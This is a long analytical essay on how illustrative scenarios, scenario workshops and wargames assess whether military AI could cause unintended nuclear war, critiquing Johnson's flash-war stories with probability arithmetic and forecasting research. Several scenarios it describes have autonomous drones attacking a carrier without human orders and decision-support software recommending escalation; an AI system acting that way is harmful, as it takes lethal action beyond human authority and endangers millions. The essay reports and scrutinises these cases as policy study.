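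3. By 07:15, hackers are breaking into American and Taiwanese military networks, automated Chinese logistics systems have started up, and China is moving the trucks that carry its nuclear missiles. At 07:20, SPRS rates all this as a major threat and recommends a show of force. The assumption is that officials would take strategic advice from software that they introduced for logistics. An American analyst could have objected that a country afraid of attack would also move its missiles.

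4. At 07:25, the White House authorises an autonomous bomber to fly over the Taiwan Strait. This assumes that a president would approve such a flight within five minutes and expect it to calm the crisis. If the bomber came from Guam, it would need about three hours to arrive, so the White House could have recalled it.

5. At 07:35, SIAS reports more communication between American commanders in the Pacific and the Pentagon. It then raises its estimate of the threat of an American first strike, and at 07:45 it recommends a limited conventional attack on American forces, including those on Guam. This assumes that the software would read busy communications as preparation for an attack. A Chinese officer could have pointed out that the hacking and the bomber flight would also explain them.

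6. At 07:50, China's military leaders authorise the attack because they fear an imminent disarming strike. This step needs them to believe that waiting would cost them their forces. They could have refused, since their mobile missiles were already moving and would have been harder to destroy than missiles in garrison.

7. At 07:55, SPRS warns Washington that the attack is coming and recommends a limited nuclear strike to make Beijing call it off. The two countries then fight a limited nuclear exchange that kills millions, and agree to stop. This assumes that a president would use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack before it had landed, and that both sides could stop afterwards. The president could have waited to see what the attack destroyed.

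Johnson gives the least detail about the last step, which is the most important one. He goes straight from the software's recommendation to the aftermath, without describing what the president knew or why the president agreed. He also never explains how a system for "non-lethal" tasks came to recommend a nuclear strike.

Some smaller details conflict too. Johnson puts the nuclear exchange on 12 December but the events leading to it on 14 June, and he has Taiwan elect a president in 2030, when no presidential election is due. These slips don't affect the causal chain, but they show that a story with exact times and names can be less carefully worked out than it looks.

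People approve the bomber flight, the conventional attack and the nuclear exchange. The two governments could therefore have fought this war without breaking the promise of human control that Biden and Xi made in 2024. The danger comes from bad advice and from the five minutes that leaders take to act on it.

### Drones out of contact

Johnson's other story, "Operation Island Freedom", begins with a deliberate war. China invades Taiwan with crewed fighters and swarms of semi-autonomous drones. Chinese underwater vehicles alert one swarm to a nearby American aircraft carrier group. The drones are low on power and out of contact with their controllers, so their software launches an attack that cripples the carrier.

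The Pentagon responds by sending a B-21 bomber, accompanied by drones, on a limited conventional strike against Yulin, the naval base on Hainan where China keeps its nuclear missile submarines. Beijing concludes that the Americans are trying to destroy its sea-based nuclear deterrent. It attacks American bases in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons and detonates a nuclear weapon at high altitude off Hawaii, where the electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics without directly damaging the islands. Beijing means the detonation as a limited signal, but neither side understands the other's signals well enough to recognise restraint.

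In an earlier version for the European Leadership Network, set in 2027, Johnson wrote that the Americans meant the Hainan strike to "degrade but not decapitate" Chinese command and control. Beijing can see bombs falling on the base where its missile submarines are, but it has no way to know that the strike's aim is limited.

AI matters much more in the first half of this story than in the second. The attack on the carrier is accidental escalation because nobody in authority orders it. The Hainan strike is inadvertent escalation, and an ordinary crewed bomber could have caused the same misunderstanding. Keeping AI out of that mission would not remove the danger, but not striking bases that house nuclear weapons might.

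China could have stopped the chain of events earlier by programming its drones to hold fire whenever they lost contact. But an enemy could then disable the whole swarm by jamming its communications. Johnson mentions an alternative in which a person makes the final decision to attack, but he expects the tactical advantages of autonomy to prevail over ethical objections.

### Changing the chain

A writer can test what AI contributes to a story by removing it. Suppose human staff officers had replaced SPRS and SIAS in the flash war and had seen the same information. They might have reached the same conclusions several hours later, in which case the AI's main contribution was speed. They might have realised that the bomber flight explained the busy communications, in which case the AI's main contribution was an error. Or they might have given the same advice just as quickly, in which case the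 AI made no difference.

Each answer calls for a different remedy, such as a mandatory delay, better testing or a change in military plans. Johnson does not make this comparison. He ends the story by asking whether AI caused the war. His fictional investigators cannot tell, because the designers cannot fully explain the software's advice and nobody kept the necessary records. In a footnote he suggests one other ending, in which commanders gain time and avert the war, but he says he lacks the space to explore the alternatives fully.

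Johnson has nevertheless published variations on his scenarios. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson 2022) sets the flash war in 2025, with the same steps at the same clock times. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson 2025), a policy note for a military AI commission that the Dutch government launched, keeps the titles of both 2030 stories but changes their causes.

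| | 2024 article | 2025 policy note |
|---|---|---|
| Flash war: whose AI drives the crisis | American and Chinese | Taiwanese and Chinese |
| Flash war: time to nuclear use | Nuclear strike recommended after 85 minutes | Nuclear exchange within 48 hours |
| Island Freedom: first clash at sea | Chinese drones attack an American carrier | An American ship's AI mistakes reconnaissance for an attack and strikes first |
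| Island Freedom: nuclear demonstration | Beijing orders it after the Hainan strike | It happens before human operators fully understand the decision |

In the new flash war, it is unclear who exchanges nuclear fire with China, because the United States plays no part and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. The scenario also depends on diplomats failing to intervene for two days, an assumption the 85-minute version did not need.

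The variations also support different policies. In the 2025 note, machines take some of the dangerous actions themselves, and Johnson recommends that several people confirm any high-stakes military action. That rule might have stopped the American ship from firing, but it would have done much less in the 2024 flash war, where people had already approved the attacks. A lesson he drew in 2022, to keep nuclear weapons and their command systems separate from conventional ones, suits that story better.

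### Four futures instead of one

Another way to build scenarios is to write several and ask other people to work on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) contains four, which the think tank prepared for a one-day workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025. More than 60 people took part. They included the Pentagon's director of NC3 and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, according to the institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025).

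The designers began with two "critical uncertainties", questions that matter a great deal and that nobody can yet answer. One was how far countries will integrate AI into nuclear command. The other was what international norms and agreements will govern it. Different answers produced four versions of the world around 2030:

| World | AI in nuclear command | International rules | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
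| AI Stability Zone | Extensive, but states bar it from changing or recommending nuclear targets | Widely accepted after near misses over Ukraine and Taiwan | People may rely too much on AI when time is short |
| AI Arms Race | Extensive, and it updates target lists in real time | None | Errors or deception may lead to war before people can intervene |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Only support tasks, such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting that are hard to verify | AI may creep into important tasks unnoticed |
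| Asymmetric Instability | Limited in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Repeated attempts that those three countries undermine | A false alarm, or cautious states giving up their restraint |

Small groups then listed the eight to ten decisions or events between 2025 and 2030 that would bring each world about, and identified uses of AI missing from its description. They also answered questions about early warning, decision support and "adaptive targeting", which means revising target lists as a situation changes. These experts worked back from a future to the present, whereas Johnson starts with an accident and works forward to a war.

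A set of scenarios lets readers compare different futures. The AI Stability Zone and the AI Arms Race both have plenty of AI in nuclear command but different rules, so readers have to consider whether the rules matter more than the technology. Someone who read only the flash war scenario might conclude that AI in nuclear command leads to disaster.

Planners can also try out a policy in each world. A government that refuses to launch on a warning from only one kind of sensor gains some protection in all four, because it can adopt that rule on its own. A treaty on AI in nuclear command would help less under Asymmetric Instability, where three nuclear-armed states would probably ignore it. Analysts can also watch for the listed events. For example, a joint American and Chinese declaration that other nuclear states signed would be a step towards the AI Stability Zone.

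The exercise could not show that rules make the world safer, because the designers had written that result into the descriptions. They also asked participants not to "fight the scenario" by disputing its premises, which keeps a one-day discussion moving but suppresses useful criticism. The question about necessary events partly makes up for this, because a world that requires ten unlikely decisions will look implausible once someone has listed them. The four worlds are also less detailed than Johnson's stories. None of them explains how a particular crisis becomes a war, so none includes a moment like the one when someone could have recalled the bomber.

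Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, expects AI to "seep into" many parts of nuclear command, including warning and planning. But he said the institute had found that NC3 operators are reluctant to adopt powerful new tools because they do not trust them or the data. Their distrust resembles the trust gap that Horowitz describes. The institute later announced four working groups to continue the research.

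### Fictional intelligence

Johnson also draws on "fictional intelligence", or FICINT, a name modelled on military abbreviations such as SIGINT for signals intelligence. The term comes from August Cole, a former defence reporter, and Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, they define it as a deliberate combination of storytelling and research.

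P. W. Singer and August Cole's rules overlap with Johnson's criteria. Every technology must exist or be in development, the story should look no more than a generation or two ahead, and the writer should cite sources, often in endnotes. Characters must behave as real people would, and plans must go wrong. In their novel *Burn-In*, an FBI agent wears glasses that draw on facial recognition cameras, but her data network connects poorly with the Washington police's older equipment.

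Cole and Singer set out to persuade more openly than Johnson does. They argue that people act on emotion as well as understanding, and that officials will read and share a good story when they would ignore a white paper. They compare the method to hiding vegetables in a child's fruit smoothie. In 2020 they wrote that fictional intelligence can sometimes be an act of prediction. When Defense One (2026) launched a series of such stories in February, Singer said the stories "are not predictions" but tools for thinking.

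Congress has used such stories at least twice. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to propose a cybersecurity strategy, published a 182-page report. The commission worried that nobody would act on its proposals, so it opened the report with a short story in which a congressional staffer drafts legislation after devastating cyberattacks on Washington. Many of the intended readers were congressional staff, and the policy proposals came straight after the story.

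The other use is in the official record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing, *The Future of War* (2023). On 9 February 2023, a subcommittee chaired by Mike Gallagher, who had also co-chaired the Solarium Commission, met to discuss whether the Pentagon was ready to deter and defeat America's adversaries. Singer (2023) submitted written testimony titled *What Would Winning Look Like?* and subtitled "A Scenario From The Future". He proposed imagining an American success from the point of view of the adversaries who fear it, and then working backwards to what would produce it. The record shows that legislators received a future-war story as testimony, but not that it changed any of their decisions.

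Most evidence that these scenarios have influence comes from their writers. *Ghost Fleet*, Cole and Singer's 2015 novel about a war in the Pacific, begins with a surprise attack that cripples American satellites and submarines. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* reports Cole and Singer's claims that the novel prompted three government investigations and gave its name to a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships. Johnson adds that American think tanks used the novel to argue that the military should shift its attention to Asia faster.

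Cole and Singer also tell of an admiral who stayed up late reading the book and was frightened to find that one of its disasters involved one of his own programmes and had an endnote. The endnote could show him that the weakness was real, but not that it would decide the outcome of a war.

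## What an illustrative scenario can and cannot establish

A story like Johnson's flash war, if it is careful, can support the claim that AI could help to start a nuclear war, that the mechanism makes sense, or that a military plan depends on an assumption nobody has examined. It might also persuade a reader that such a war is likely, or that AI would be to blame for it, but those claims need evidence that a story cannot supply.

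### What a story can support

A scenario shows that an outcome is possible only if each of its steps is possible, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the story. Some of that evidence may appear after the story is written. The American false alarm of June 1980 showed that false warnings can set off precautions like those in Gromyko's 1958 story about bombers over the Arctic. His story also has the two air fleets meet, which has never happened.

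Showing that a scenario is possible establishes little, however. A writer could change one line of Johnson's flash war so that the Chinese software attributes the busy American communications to the hacking. The crisis might then be over by eight in the morning, and that version is just as possible as Johnson's.

A mechanism is coherent if each step gives people a reason to take the next one. Telling it as a story makes gaps easier to see, because a storyteller has to decide how many minutes each person had and what they would have done with more, while a theorist can simply write that AI "compresses decision time". In the flash war, the Chinese leaders have a reason to attack, but the story gives no reason for the American president to respond with nuclear weapons. A reader can therefore find the conventional attack plausible and the account of the nuclear exchange incomplete.

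Stories are most useful for exposing hidden assumptions, and one believable counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a plan cannot go wrong. The American strike on Hainan in Johnson's other scenario works only if Chinese commanders can tell that it is limited. That assumption is part of the plan, so it remains a problem even if the drone swarms are far-fetched. Planners can examine it by asking what Chinese commanders would see and hear in the first hour.

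### Testing a theory with an invented war

Johnson also uses his scenarios to assess two interpretations of the stability-instability paradox, which Christopher Watterson distinguished in a study of the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. In the "red-line" model, states start small wars because they trust the nuclear balance to stop those wars from growing. In the "brinkmanship" model, states accept a real danger of losing control because fear of it may make the opponent give way. Johnson concludes that his scenarios support the brinkmanship model, though he writes that their purpose is to "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)".

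The two models differ on how likely a small war is to become an all-out nuclear war. The red-line model treats the chance as negligible, while the brinkmanship model predicts a risk that nobody can remove. Because a negligible chance is still more than zero, a supporter of the red-line model could accept every step of the flash war and reply that it is the one case in ten thousand. Johnson gives no probability, so his story cannot show which model is right.

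The models also differ on motives, which are hardly developed in the stories. The flash war begins with a collision at sea. In the other scenario, an ailing Xi Jinping invades Taiwan to secure his legacy, and Johnson does not say whether Xi expects the nuclear balance to protect him or hopes the danger will frighten Washington. The American bomber flight comes closest to brinkmanship, but Johnson doesn't explain whether the White House orders it because it seems safe or because it seems dangerous, and either motive would fit the plot.

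Johnson's invented war between the United States and China also cannot test a theory, because a test must be able to fail and he chose the ending. He presents the scenario as a way to widen the evidence beyond the two usual pairs of rivals, but scholars who studied those real cases could find something they did not expect. A supporter of the red-line model could write an equally careful story in which the two countries fight over Taiwan for a month and then stop, and would have as much right as Johnson to claim it as support.

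Some of his wording goes further than his stated purpose. Both of his hypotheses say that AI would increase the likelihood of unintended nuclear use, and he writes that the scenarios offer "foresight into the probability of future AI-enabled war". One scenario cannot show that AI makes unintended nuclear use more likely, because that requires comparing how often it happens with and without AI.

The scenarios count against the stronger theory that a small war between nuclear powers cannot escalate at all. They can also suggest what evidence to look for. Documents showing that Pakistan's leaders in 1999 thought escalation almost impossible would favour the red-line model, while documents showing that they were counting on India's fear of escalation would favour the brinkmanship model.

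### One story, many pathways

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. For the whole scenario to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 per cent.

Seven steps lead from the sinking of the Chinese vessel to the nuclear exchange in the flash war. If each had an even chance, the whole sequence would have a less than 1 per cent chance of happening. Adding a detail, such as the type of bomber, can make the story easier to picture but cannot make it more likely.

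It would be a mistake to conclude that the risk of nuclear war is therefore small, because the same outcome can come about in other ways. Suppose that there are 50 independent pathways to nuclear use over some period, each with a 1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. The total depends on both the number of pathways and the chance of each:

| Independent pathways | 1% each | 0.1% each | 0.01% each |
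|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 4.9% |

Nobody knows which cell describes the real world. Showing that a particular scenario is very unlikely says little about the total probability. Nor does publishing fifty scenarios show that the total is large, because many of them may be versions of the same pathway. If a writer replaces the bomber in the flash war with a destroyer, the new story shares the original's 1 per cent rather than adding another.

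The total risk also depends heavily on whether the pathways are independent. Suppose all 50 can begin only in a serious crisis over Taiwan, which has a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and each pathway has a 10 per cent chance once the crisis has begun. Each still has a 1 per cent chance overall. If the pathways are independent within the crisis, at least one is almost certain to occur there, so the total risk is about 10 per cent, instead of the 39 per cent for pathways that are independent overall. If nothing is known about how the pathways are related, the total could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if they all occur together or not at all, to 50 per cent, if no two can occur together.

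When pathways share a step, one policy measure may block many of them. Suppose 30 of the 50 independent pathways involve a government launching on a warning from only one kind of sensor. If the government reliably gave up that practice, 20 pathways would be left and the total risk would fall from 39 per cent to 18 per cent. A set of scenarios can help planners find such shared steps even if nobody can say how likely any of the scenarios is.

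### Whether AI made the difference

Blaming AI for a war requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. Suppose crises of a certain kind end in nuclear war 2 per cent of the time when only people advise the leaders, and 3 per cent of the time when AI advises them as well. AI then raises the risk by half. But if AI never prevents a nuclear war that would otherwise have occurred, two out of three nuclear wars in the crises with AI would have happened without it.

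A story with AI in every scene could depict any of the three. Rewriting it with human staff in place of the software does not settle which one it depicts, because the writer also decides how that version ends. But the rewrite does turn a general worry into a specific claim. If the writer thinks a human staff would have questioned the intelligence that the software accepted, researchers can give both the same intelligence and compare how they respond.

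### How stories distort judgement

Most readers do not multiply probabilities as they read. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested whether adding a cause to an event makes the event seem more likely. Its most relevant subjects were 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

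The suspension and the invasion together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension. Yet the forecasters' average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with the invasion. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) The forecasters made the same error about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, which they rated at 0.22 per cent by itself and 0.36 per cent when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

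Students did much the same. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia estimated the probability that a flood would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Their estimates averaged 2.2 per cent for a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1 per cent for a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. A forecaster might give an invasion of Poland a 1 per cent chance, and a break in relations a 30 per cent chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is 0.3 per cent, but the 30 per cent figure comes to mind more easily and raises the estimate.

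Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another test, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent thought it more likely than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Scenario writers supply motives as part of their craft, so a reader of the flash war may find China's attack more likely because Johnson gives a reason for it.

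The Polish result can be read more charitably. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about the invasion may have learned of a route to a rupture that the others had overlooked, in which case the 0.14 per cent was too low. The experiment cannot show which group was closer to the truth, but it does show that stating a cause explicitly raised professional forecasters' estimates more than threefold.

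Some psychologists also argue that people asked which outcome is more "probable" answer a different question, such as which makes better sense. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to avoid the word by offering a bet. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was the same as another with an extra green roll at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence.

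Students made this error less often when they were asked for counts instead of percentages. In a question about men in British Columbia, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25 per cent, and to 11 per cent among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates do not show how common the error is in ordinary life.

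They also warned of an opposite error. People tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and to underestimate the chance of one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A reader may therefore overestimate the probability of the flash war while underestimating the probability of nuclear war in general.

### When experts imagine many futures

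Consultants often recommend imagining several futures as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts, and Econlib (2006), an economics website, summarises the results from his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts considered detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

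A total above 100 per cent is an error whatever happens in Canada. An analyst could scale all the estimates down in proportion, turning 30 per cent into 19, but this would correct each one only if the stories had inflated them all by the same factor.

The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised the probabilities of events that did not occur. This finding is weaker than the one about totals. Canada has not broken up, but Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by little more than one percentage point, so it was not obviously foolish for an expert to have thought secession quite likely.

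The experts most affected were those Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. The "hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory, dismissed the odd scenarios and so avoided the error. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar pattern when experts looked back at history. Those with strong theories tended to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out very differently. Many could surprise themselves by thinking through a particular what-if, but the more effort they put into such exercises, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many alternatives.

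The same scenario may therefore help one reader and mislead another. A strategist who is certain that nuclear deterrence works could benefit from reading the flash war scenario, while an analyst who has already read a dozen such stories may need to count pathways instead.

### The case against premature numbers

Defenders of scenarios reply that probabilities can mislead too. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes how security planners usually estimate the probability and impact of each scenario and then rank the options. When a probability is very small, they tend to round it down to zero and leave the event out of the plan. Describing the event in a story keeps planners aware of it. Herman Kahn, the Cold War nuclear strategist, proposed that policymakers use scenarios as artificial case histories where real ones were lacking.

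Many scenario planners go further, according to *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021). They hold that there are so many possible futures that people can judge them only by plausibility. This view has some force for a nuclear war involving AI, since there is no past frequency on which to base a probability.

Governments can sometimes decide whether to take a precaution without a reliable estimate of the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and a nuclear war would cost a million. The precaution is worth taking if it lowers the chance of war by more than one in a million. A precaution that removes a tenth of the risk would pass that test whether the risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

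This reasoning fails when the precaution creates its own nuclear risk. Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack makes a government less likely to launch in response to a false alarm, but it might encourage a rival to attempt a disarming strike. The government then has to compare two small probabilities. Scenario writers can make both dangers frightening without establishing which is greater.

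Some experimental evidence supports the claim by defenders of scenarios that they can widen people's thinking. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) modified a popular method and tested it in a controlled experiment, where the modified method prompted people to consider surprising extremes. But considering an extreme is different from judging its probability well, and Tetlock's experts got worse at judging probabilities when they considered extremes.

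Numerical forecasts about world politics are sometimes justified. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, but not on changes to borders.

Tetlock and Scoblic propose combining scenarios with forecasting. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a summary of a paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, makes a similar case: scenarios suggest what could happen but not which future is more likely, while forecasts give probabilities only for narrow questions. The flash war could supply such questions. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, by 2030, the United States will let software recommend military responses to its president, though they cannot sensibly estimate the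 chance of the exact 85 minutes Johnson describes. If the answer were almost certainly no, the scenario would matter less.

### Scenarios written by AI during a crisis

Planners normally discuss scenarios in a seminar room, with time to argue. In later work, Johnson considers what would happen if generative AI produced scenarios for leaders during a nuclear crisis. Such a system could invent an enemy's next moves, animate them on a screen and assign each a probability. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight". He worries that it merges imagining what could happen with estimating what will happen, so that leaders mistake a story for a forecast and then for advice.

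He describes three ways this could make a crisis more dangerous. Software that keeps generating rare paths to nuclear war could make them seem normal, until planners build them into doctrine. It could also make an ambiguous act look like proof of hostile intent. And when leaders prepare for an attack the software has depicted, the other side may see those preparations and respond in ways that help bring the attack about.

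Johnson illustrates the argument with two more fictional crises. In the first, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire gives an 82 per cent probability that China will strike Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that China may only be holding a drill, but his admiral fears another Pearl Harbor. American forces raise their alert level and disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91 per cent, China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire raises its estimate to 95 per cent.

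Starfire made an error in that last step. By raising its estimate from 82 to 95 per cent, it treated China as about four times as likely to mobilise if it was planning to attack as if it was not. But China mobilised in response to the American dispersal. If it would have done so whatever its plans, the mobilisation was no evidence of those plans, and the estimate should have stayed at 82 per cent. Human intelligence officers can make the same mistake, and software could avoid it by treating its own side's moves as a possible cause of what it observes.

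The other crisis is set in South Asia in 2029. An Indian system detects fuel convoys and road closures near Pakistani missile units and estimates a 74 per cent chance that Pakistan is about to make a nuclear threat. An analyst points out that the convoys fit Pakistan's annual exercise, but ministers order a partial dispersal anyway. Pakistan's software classifies this as preparation for a disarming attack, and Pakistan moves a missile battery.

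This argument also rests on fictional scenarios. Johnson wrote them with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, partly to show how such models depict nuclear crises. The scenarios may show what a model writes when a researcher asks for a story about escalation, but they cannot show that a military system would produce the same estimates. Nor can they show that an admiral would obey those estimates, because the plot requires Johnson's leaders to give way to the machine.

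Johnson also uses a real event from 2025, when Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint. Johnson suggests that an AI system might have classified the attack simply as aggression, but this is a guess, because nobody had tested a system on the case.

Some evidence from outside the stories supports Johnson's argument. Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities after working through scenarios, which makes it more believable that a stream of vivid AI-generated futures would lead a military staff to do the same. Those experts, though, were not in a crisis or receiving predictions from a machine. Johnson also cites evidence against his argument, a 2024 game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which players took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the AI's reasoning.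 He accepts that well-designed systems could support restraint, and other scholars argue that AI could help leaders see a crisis from the opponent's side.

Johnson recommends training leaders to interrupt their first reactions, as doctors do when they pause to recheck a diagnosis and pilots do with checklists. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest one item for such a checklist. An officer who sees "82 per cent" could ask how many of 100 similar build-ups had led to a Chinese attack. For most nuclear crises there would be no such record, and the officer would learn that the figure was not based on past cases.

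### Questions to put to a scenario

A reader can learn more from a scenario by questioning it than by deciding whether it sounds realistic:

- Which steps have happened before? A false alarm has many precedents. A president who uses nuclear weapons on the advice of software has none.
- Out of 100 crises that began this way, how many would reach each later step? Even rough counts make it harder to forget that each step loses some of them.
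- What other routes lead to the same ending, and which steps do they share? A shared step is a better target for policy than the most dramatic one.
- What ending would have counted against the writer's theory? If the writer would have explained any ending equally well, the story does not test the theory.
- Does the lesson depend on the story coming true? A flaw in a war plan is worth fixing even if the war in the story never occurs, but a large investment against one particular attack needs some evidence that the attack is likely.
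- Would the story end in the same way without AI? In the Starfire story, human officers who merely called an attack "likely" might have set off the same alerts and the same Chinese response. If so, the danger lies mainly in how each side reacts to the other's precautions, and better software would leave much of it in place. If the admiral would have listened to his intelligence officer had there been no 82 per cent on the screen, the number itself did the damage.

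## Wargames with human players

In a wargame, people play the leaders or commanders of a country in an invented crisis and decide what it does. The designer writes how the crisis begins, as Johnson does in his stories, but the players choose what happens next, so the ending can surprise everyone. One player may do something that had never occurred to the others. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong recalls Schelling's argument for playing such games, which is that even very intelligent people cannot list things that have never occurred to them.

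Designers still decide what the players know, which options they have and, in many games, what the other side does.

A traditional wargame usually brings people together once. In 1983 an American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that it shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single game can expose a bad assumption, but it can't show what caused the ending, because other players, or the same ones a week later, might have stopped before the nuclear exchange.

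In an experimental wargame, researchers compare versions of a crisis that differ in only one factor. They assign players to the versions at random and repeat the game with several teams. Random assignment makes it unlikely that all the hawkish players end up in one version, and repetition shows how much teams differ even when they play the same version. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) applies this method to AI. To find out whether decision-support software in nuclear command makes escalation more likely, researchers have to run the crisis with and without the software.

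### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used this method to study cyberattacks on nuclear command systems (NC3). Over about two years, 580 people played in 115 teams, online and at venues including the US Naval War College, a nuclear weapons laboratory and several universities. About 71 per cent of the players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 18 per cent were students or beginners.

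Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which faces an equally strong nuclear power, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region and seizes the region. In the second, it invades and prepares its nuclear forces. Each team received two cards. One showed whether the team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. The other showed whether Other State had the same kind of weapon against Our State. The researchers assigned the four possible combinations at random.

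By Ellsberg's reasoning, a team that might lose its ability to retaliate had more reason to strike first. Yet no team with only that weakness did so:

| Has the cyber weapon | Has the weakness | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, or about nine or ten teams. If half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that those nine or ten teams all had it is at most about 1 in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much less certain, because it comes from only about three teams.

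The players' explanations were consistent with these results. Many of those with only the weakness doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work, which made them careful. Those with the cyber weapon saw an opportunity. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes, and only four didn't use it. Around 30 per cent of the teams that had no such weapon included one in their plans anyway.

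Sharing the weakness restrained teams only while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, compared with about half that share of teams that also had the weakness. In the second, more serious scenario, 92 per cent of teams with both used the weapon.

Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. They deliberately made the weapon more effective than a real one was likely to be, and players could reasonably assume that a designer would not give them a weapon that didn't work. But teams trusted the card describing the weapon more than the card describing the weakness, although the wording was almost the same. Many teams planned to patch the weakness even though they had been told that nobody knew how.

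The lack of panic is harder to interpret because each team made one plan per scenario and had no live opponent, so the game left out the mutual fear in Schelling's burglar story. It also left out Other State's response to the cyberattack. Many players chose the cyber weapon because it seemed less escalatory than bombing, but a government that suddenly found it could not launch its missiles might well see the cyberattack as at least as escalatory.

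Many teams with the weakness gave junior commanders, or machines, the authority to retaliate, which also worried the researchers. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces so that Other State would see no point in attacking the team's command system. This supports Horowitz's prediction about insecure states and automation, and other motives are a less likely explanation here because the researchers assigned the weakness at random. The support is modest because it rests mainly on teams' written plans, and a dead hand system is much easier to plan than to build.

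### Losing a drone and losing a crew

An accidental clash between machines leads to war only if people respond badly. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether shooting down a drone causes less escalation than shooting down a crewed aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams playing American military planners. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams were told they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost an MC-12 aeroplane and its crew of four.

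All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the drone teams proposed strikes. One agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," and some players joked about sending Katunia a bill. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical inference, but chance alone was unlikely to produce this result. If three of the teams would have proposed strikes whatever they lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three.

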